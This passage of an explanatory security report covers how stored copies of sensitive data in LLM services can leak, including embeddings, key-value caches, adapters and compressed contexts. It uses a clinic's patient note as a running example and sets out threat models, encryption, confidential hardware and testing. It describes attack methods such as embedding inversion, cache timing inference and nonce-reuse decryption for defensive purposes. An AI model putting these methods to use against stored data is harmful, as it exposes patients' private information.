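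OWASP also published a guide to data security in March 2026. *AI Data Protection in 2026*, an article on the guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, recommends partitioning key-value caches to prevent side-channel leaks. The guide may therefore cover one kind of cache leak that the top ten doesn't name.

NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning known as AI 100-2. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks largely by the attacker's goal. One such goal is to breach privacy, and the attacks listed under it include extracting training data and testing whether a particular record was in that data. The edition dates from March 2025, eleven months before Luo and colleagues presented their attacks on caches. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev describes the taxonomy as "maintained annually"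 and lists a further edition without a date.

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the steps attackers take against AI systems. Version 2026.07 lists vector databases among the systems an intruder may move to after breaking in, and model repositories and general file stores as common places to collect data. But the technique in MITRE's *RAG Databases* is to prompt an AI service to retrieve documents, which does not involve inverting stolen vectors.

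In the table, "explicit" means that a framework names the stored form, the place that holds it or an attack on it. "By implication" means that a broader category in the framework would cover a leak from the stored form, even if the framework doesn't discuss that form.

| Stored form | OWASP's vector entry | Rest of OWASP's 2026 list | NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE's ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
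| Embeddings | Explicit | By implication | By implication | Explicit, as vector databases |
| Key-value caches | Absent | By implication | By implication | By implication |
| Compressed contexts | Absent | By implication | By implication | By implication |
| Adapters | Absent | By implication | By implication | By implication |
| Model weights | Absent | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit, as model repositories |

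The implied coverage in these frameworks helps only a reader who already knows that a cache or an adapter can reveal the data it was made from. If the clinic's security officer used the frameworks as a checklist, they would find the search index listed but would have to think of the compressed patient files on their own.

Even an explicit entry can lead a reader to the wrong defence. Singh and colleagues match OWASP's vector entry to CWE-203 and CWE-208, two items in MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Both concern observable differences in how a system behaves, such as its response time. A thief with a copy of the clinic's index doesn't need to observe the system, so hiding those differences would not protect the patient's note.

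## A threat model and defences for every stored copy

Because the published frameworks don't name every stored copy, an organisation has to work out its own threat model, an account of who might obtain each copy and what they could do with it. The clinic can do this in four steps:

1. List every transformed copy, with its location and lifetime.
2. Name the people who could reach each copy: another user, another customer, a thief with a backup, an operator of the machines, an insider, or anyone who receives the model's weights.
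3. Write down what else each of them has, such as the model, permission to send it queries, or a list of likely values.
4. State what they want, from the exact text down to the bare fact that the note exists.

The list should include unintended copies. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, running partly on a graphics processor and partly on the computer's main processor. The researchers put unique marker strings in a prompt, copied the computer's ordinary memory right after the request, and found nine of the markers there. In another test, they still recovered all sixteen markers after two further requests. Other configurations may behave differently, but if the clinic ran its own model this way, the patient's note could remain in memory as text after the software had finished with it.

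Staab and colleagues use a similar case, a hospital that sends patient data to a cloud provider, and distinguish six adversaries by where they gain access. Four intercept data on its way into training or a request, before or after the hospital processes it. One accesses the hospital's stored data, and one obtains the trained model. A defence at an early point often protects later points too. For example, if a name never leaves the patient's phone, no later intruder can find it. For the clinic, a single adversary for stored data is too broad, because a thief can read a text log immediately but needs a model to read an embedding.

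What adversaries already know can matter more than their technical skill. Suppose the patient's husband also uses the clinic's assistant. He knows her name and when she changed her medication, and he may have narrowed the drug down to two. He wants to know whether she wrote to the clinic and which of the two drugs she takes. That is two bits of information, and he doesn't need her exact words to get it. A professional thief with a stolen backup has better tools but has never heard of her, and would probably search for card numbers or other text worth selling.

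The table applies the four steps to her note.

| Copy | Location and lifetime | Who could reach it | What else they would need | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text log | Clinic's database, for as long as its rules require; provider's servers, usually up to 30 days | Clinic staff, provider's staff, thief with a backup | Nothing | Exact text |
| Leftover text in memory | The machine that ran the model, until other data overwrites it | Anyone who can copy that memory | Nothing | Exact text |
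| Embedding | Search index and backups, until deletion | Database host, clinic's developers, thief with a backup | Use of the embedding model, or some texts with their embeddings | Topic and some names; sometimes a whole sentence if the clinic embedded sentences separately |
| Key-value cache, read directly | Provider's memory or disks, from minutes to a day or more | Provider's operators, thief with a disk | The model's weights, and the key if the provider encrypts the cache | Exact text |
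| Key-value cache, observed through timing or token counts | The same | Another patient using the assistant | The text before the secret, and a short list of guesses | Presence, or one short value |
| Compressed context | Clinic's storage, until deletion | Clinic's developers, thief with a backup | The model that reads it | Answers to questions about her, perhaps some wording |
| Adapter | Clinic's or provider's storage, until deletion | Anyone who can use the assistant or copy the file | The text before the secret | Short values such as a phone number |
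| Weights of a later general model | Wherever anyone keeps the model, indefinitely | Anyone who can use or download the model | The text before the secret | Usually nothing, in rare cases an exact passage |

The clinic should start with the rows where the adversary needs nothing beyond access to the stored copy. Encrypting a cache does little to protect a note that half the staff can read in a log.

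### Storing less and expiring it sooner

The clinic doesn't need to protect copies it never makes. Staab and colleagues describe several ways to hold less data. An organisation can drop whole records, leave out or blur some of the values in each record, or transform the records into a form that people can't interpret, such as embeddings. Embeddings alone give weak protection because an attacker may be able to invert them.

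Blurring can hide a detail while keeping the note searchable. Before embedding the patient's note, the clinic could replace the drug's name with its class, "antidepressant". A doctor who searches for "anxiety after switching antidepressants" would still find the note. If the clinic prescribes 100 drugs, ten in each class, a thief who identified the class would still have ten drugs to choose from. The doctor would have to open the full record to see which drug it was.

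A shorter lifetime for cache entries limits what a single theft can reveal. If patients write at a steady rate, a thief who copies a disk of caches gets 1/288 as many notes when entries last five minutes as when they last a day. A shorter lifetime doesn't stop an administrator who copies every new entry as it arrives.

Deletion also has to cover copies left in memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a clean-up routine reduced the amount of readable text by 69% but the number of recoverable copies in memory by only about 29%, so most copies remained. Overwriting the key-value cache with zeros changed response times by less than 0.6%.

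### Access rules and separate customers

A transformed copy should have the same access rules as its source. For an embedding, the clinic can store the patient's number with the vector and check it against the user's permissions before searching. If the software instead searches all the notes first and hides forbidden results afterwards, a receptionist who types the patient's name and "panic attacks" may see "one result hidden" and correctly infer that the patient's notes mention panic attacks.

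A copy made from several sources should be open only to people who may read all of them:

readers(copy) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Suppose a doctor and a psychiatrist are allowed to read one letter, and the doctor and a physiotherapist are allowed to read another. Only the doctor should be able to use an adapter trained on both. With 20,000 letters, there may be nobody who is allowed to read them all. The clinic then has to train separate adapters for its departments, remove the restricted details before training, or accept that the adapter weakens its access rules.

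Access rules apply only to people who go through the clinic's software, so they don't stop someone who copies the underlying files, such as the database host or a thief with a backup. The check is a simple comparison of labels, so most of the effort is probably in keeping the labels correct as staff and patients change.

Separating customers means giving each one its own index, caches and adapters, so that one customer's requests never touch another's data. Separate caches can lengthen the wait for a reply, especially with larger models. *Here is a GIFT* proposes software that tracks which user owns each block of cache, including blocks that move out of the graphics processor and back. None of these measures protects customers from the operator of the shared system. The clinic also has to keep its own patients' data separate, because the provider may treat them all as one customer.

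### Encryption keys for each customer

Authenticated encryption, which VeilKV uses for caches, can protect any stored copy from people who get past the access rules.

The method is only as good as its use of keys. AES-GCM, the usual form of authenticated encryption, combines the data *p* with a stream of random-looking bits *s*. It computes this stream from the key and a nonce, a number that the system must use only once with that key. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

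*c* = *p* ⊕ *s*

If the system uses the same key and nonce for two texts, both get the same stream, and combining the results removes it:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

An attacker who wrote the first text can now read the second. If the stream is 0110, the attacker's text 1010 becomes 1100, and the patient's text 0011 becomes 0101. The attacker computes 1100 ⊕ 0101 ⊕ 1010 and gets 0011, the patient's text. VeilKV guards against this kind of mistake by rejecting any request nonce it has already received, even after a restart. *Here is a GIFT* warns of a related problem, in which identical tokens look identical after encryption if a system encrypts each token separately with the same key and no other variation.

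Yi and colleagues conclude from their attack on KV-Cloak that each secret should cover the smallest practical scope. A common arrangement uses two levels of keys. The system encrypts each customer's or patient's data with its own random key, then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves a dedicated security device. An AES key takes up 32 bytes, so separate keys for 10,000 patients need only 320 kilobytes.

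The patient keys should be random. If they were calculated from the master key and the patient's number, anyone with access to the master key could recreate a patient's key after the clinic had destroyed it. The clinic also has to keep its list of encrypted keys out of long-lived backups, because restoring an old list would bring the destroyed keys back.

Rotation means switching to a new key at regular intervals. Suppose a provider uses a new cache key every day and keeps no cache longer than 24 hours. All of Monday's caches expire by the end of Tuesday, and the provider can then destroy Monday's key. After that, nobody can read Monday's caches, even those left in a forgotten backup. A thief who obtains one day's key can open only that day's caches. But if the thief already has those caches, re-encrypting the provider's copies with a new key doesn't help.

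Yi and colleagues say that a production version of VeilKV would also need hardware to isolate its keys and a record of key versions that nobody can roll back. Without such a record, an operator might restore an old version and make a retired key valid again.

The main objection to encrypting caches has been that it is slow. Luo and colleagues measured about 3 seconds per gigabyte for AES. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a limit of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for AES-GCM on one processor core, or 0.07 seconds per gigabyte. At that speed, encrypting the cache of the patient's note would take 3 milliseconds. Decrypting the cache of her 20,000-token file would take 0.19 seconds, compared with nearly 8 seconds at VeilKV's speed.

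The difference comes from the implementation. Modern processors have built-in instructions for AES. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) turned these off, and encrypted transfers fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Moving the data takes extra time, but the time spent on encryption itself is no longer a good reason to store caches unprotected.

Encryption protects a copy only until the software decrypts it for use. Encrypting the disks of an ordinary vector database therefore protects the clinic from a stolen backup but not from the database host.

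### Confidential hardware

Confidential hardware lets a service run on a computer whose operator can't read the service's memory. In the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the main processor encrypts that memory with keys the operator never receives, and detects tampering. Data also travels encrypted to the graphics processor. Before sending anything, a customer can ask the chips for a signed statement of which software they started, a check called attestation.

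*CloakLM* (2026) explains that a graphics processor's hardware controls which programs can read its main memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, because a model reads its weights constantly and encrypting every access would be too slow. A running model's keys and values are therefore also unencrypted in that memory, and their secrecy depends on the access controls.

This stops an administrator, another customer on the same machine, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's system. It doesn't stop the approved software from writing the patient's note to a log. Attestation confirms which software is running, but someone still has to check what that software does. Yin and Wang also found that on servers with several linked graphics processors, a customer can't yet verify the software that controls the links.

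The cost depends mostly on how often data crosses into and out of the graphics processor.

| Task | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a large model on four or eight processors, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model with vLLM | 13% to 27% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a model on one processor with unmodified software | 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
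| Training on eight processors | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the loss to the small commands that the main processor sends to the graphics processor. In their simplified model, each generation step needs about 181 of these commands, and protection adds at least 12 microseconds to each command. When the main processor sent the commands separately, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single command, protection added less than 4% to the step time.

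Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business. Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection holds against an attacker, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Their results are good evidence that confidential hardware can be fast, but a provider that simply switches it on may lose a third of its capacity.

### When the cache leaves the protected area

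Luo and colleagues' attacks apply to services that move caches out of the hardware-protected area without encrypting them. In these services, the hardware protects the calculation but not the cache.

The service can instead move the cache into the protected part of the computer's ordinary memory, but protection makes this slower. Yin and Wang measured transfers to the graphics processor at 11.3 gigabytes per second with protection and 55.5 without. In a test that kept moving caches in and out, the wait for the first word of a reply rose by 131%. Most of the slowdown came from software that tried to do several transfers at once, which the protected link can't do. After Yin and Wang changed a scheduling setting, the increase was 2%.

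If protected memory is also full, the service can encrypt the cache and store it outside. The table gives estimates of how long it would take to bring back the 2.6-gigabyte cache of the patient's 20,000-token file. They combine Yin and Wang's transfer speed, Asad and Grunseid's encryption speed, and Luo and colleagues' time for computing a cache. These three figures come from different machines, so the estimates are rough.

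| What the service does with the cache | Can the operator read it? | Time to bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in protected ordinary memory | No | 0.23 seconds |
| Stores it outside, unencrypted | Yes | 0.23 seconds, plus time to fetch it |
| Stores it outside, encrypted | No, if the keys stay inside | 0.42 seconds, plus time to fetch it |
| Deletes it and computes it again | No | About 9 seconds |

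Encrypting the cache adds about a fifth of a second on a long file, but reloading it is still roughly twenty times as fast as computing it again. The provider can therefore keep most of the speed without exposing the cache.

The protected memory in *Here is a GIFT* avoids the extra encryption but is limited in size, and it doesn't help when one machine computes a cache and another uses it. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between machines, but they expect them to be harder under confidential computing. A clinic that relies on confidential hardware should therefore ask its provider where caches go when memory runs out.

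### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate with data that it can't read. If *E* encrypts a number and *D* decrypts it, the server has two operations, ⊞ and ⊠, that work on encrypted numbers:

*D*(*E*(*a*) ⊞ *E*(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

*D*(*E*(*a*) ⊠ *E*(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

The clinic would encrypt the patient's note, the provider would run the model on the encrypted note, and only the clinic could decrypt the reply. Neither the provider's staff nor a thief with the provider's disks could read the note or its cache.

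Running a model on encrypted data has two main difficulties. The model uses some functions that aren't sums or products, so developers have to approximate them or calculate them another way. Each multiplication also adds a little noise to the encrypted result, and the server has to run a slow refresh procedure called bootstrapping before the noise makes the result unreadable.

*Cachemir* uses homomorphic encryption for the whole calculation and approximates the difficult functions with polynomials. This hardly affected the model's accuracy on two tests. Llama 3 8B took 1.61 minutes per token on one graphics processor, a figure its developers obtained by adding up the times of the separate parts. Bootstrapping accounted for 59% of the time.

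*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoGen, a system that uses homomorphic encryption for sums and products and has the customer and the server compute other functions together. For these functions, the server subtracts a random number *r* from the encrypted value *x*, and the customer decrypts the result. The customer then has *x* − *r* and the server has *r*, so neither knows *x*. The customer's computer has to take part for every token.

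| | CryptoGen | Cachemir |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, 12 layers | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers |
| Hardware | Workstation with 16 processor cores | One A100 graphics processor |
| Time per layer for one token, at a length of 512 tokens | 65.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Time per token | About 13 minutes | 1.61 minutes |
| Work for the customer | Takes part throughout | Encrypts the prompt and decrypts the reply |

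The CryptoGen time per token is 12 times its time for one layer. The two systems ran on such different hardware that the table doesn't show which method is better. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues report that CryptoGen was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast per token as BOLT, an earlier system, but their timings for a single layer show a speedup of only 1.2 to 3.4 times.

At Cachemir's speed, a 100-token reply would take about 2.7 hours. Cachemir also needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory for the model's weights. Cachemir and CryptoGen both assume that the server follows the agreed steps, though it may try to learn from what it sees. CryptoGen's threat model also excludes side channels.

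*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) says that such cryptographic methods typically make a service more than 100 times slower. It proposes a compromise in which confidential hardware does everything except the largest multiplications, which it disguises and sends to an ordinary graphics processor. This is obfuscation, so its security depends on whether the disguise withstands attack.

Searching embeddings is a more realistic use of homomorphic encryption, because comparing two vectors requires only multiplication and addition. Mu and colleagues list this kind of encrypted search among the defences for retrieval systems. The clinic could compute the embeddings on its own machines and encrypt them before sending them to the database host.

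### How to test a defence

Testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except its keys. Designs become public when developers publish their code or employees change jobs, and an organisation can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design.

The attacker in the test should also choose inputs and adapt to the defence. For a protected cache, that means submitting repeated tokens and pairs of prompts that differ in one place. For noisy embeddings, it means retraining the attack on noisy examples and averaging several versions of the same vector.

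Designers can do part of this on paper by counting how many different results an attacker would see from a chosen input, as Yi and colleagues did for KV-Cloak.

Tests need to measure whether an attacker can recover a secret from a small set, such as one of 100 diagnoses, as well as whole texts. They also need a control that measures how well the attacker does without the protected copy. Yi and colleagues included such a control in their test with 100 possible secrets, and without the recovered tokens, the attacker did no better than guessing.

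Exact matches are a poor measure of harm. Yi and colleagues' attack identified most of those secrets, although it almost never reconstructed a whole prompt exactly. Staab and colleagues describe two other useful measures: whether an attacker can link a record to another source of data, and whether they can single out one person. Staab and colleagues also ask whether the average or the worst case should count. A defence that protects 99% of patients does well on average even if it exposes everyone with a rare disease, the patients who need protection most.

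A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some doubt. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%, or about 300 patients out of 10,000. This estimate covers only the attack that the testers tried.

Finally, testers should check that the system still works, because a change that stops an attack by leaving the model unable to use the cache properly isn't a defence.

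### What to do first

A clinic with one developer and a small budget can't do all of this. A sensible order would be:

1. **Make fewer copies and delete them sooner.** This works against every adversary in the table, including those the clinic hasn't thought of, and it often saves money. The clinic should begin by keeping patient records out of model training, because it can delete an embedding but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. If it has to train on records, it should use an adapter that it can throw away, with private training if accuracy allows. It shouldn't count on unlearning to correct a mistake later.
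2. **Apply the source's access rules to every copy and separate patients from each other.** A receptionist or a patient's husband needs little technical skill to misuse the assistant, and both have a reason to be curious about people they know. The clinic can set these rules in its own software without waiting for its provider.
3. **Encrypt indexes, compressed files, adapters and backups.** One stolen backup can expose every patient at once. Standard tools can encrypt all of these, so most of the work is in managing the keys. Noise or rounding can make stolen embeddings harder to read, but neither should replace encryption.
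4. **Question the provider about its caches.** The clinic can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can ask how long caches last, whether they reach a disk, who holds the keys and which customers share them. It can then choose a provider, or turn caching off for patients' messages.
5. **Pay for confidential hardware if the provider's own staff are a serious concern.** The loss of speed can be small, but somebody has to configure the system, check the attestation and find out where the caches go. For a small clinic, that effort will usually do more good in the first three steps.
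6. **Leave computing on encrypted data for later, except perhaps for search.** It offers the strongest protection from the provider, but a patient who reports panic attacks can't wait nearly three hours for a short reply.
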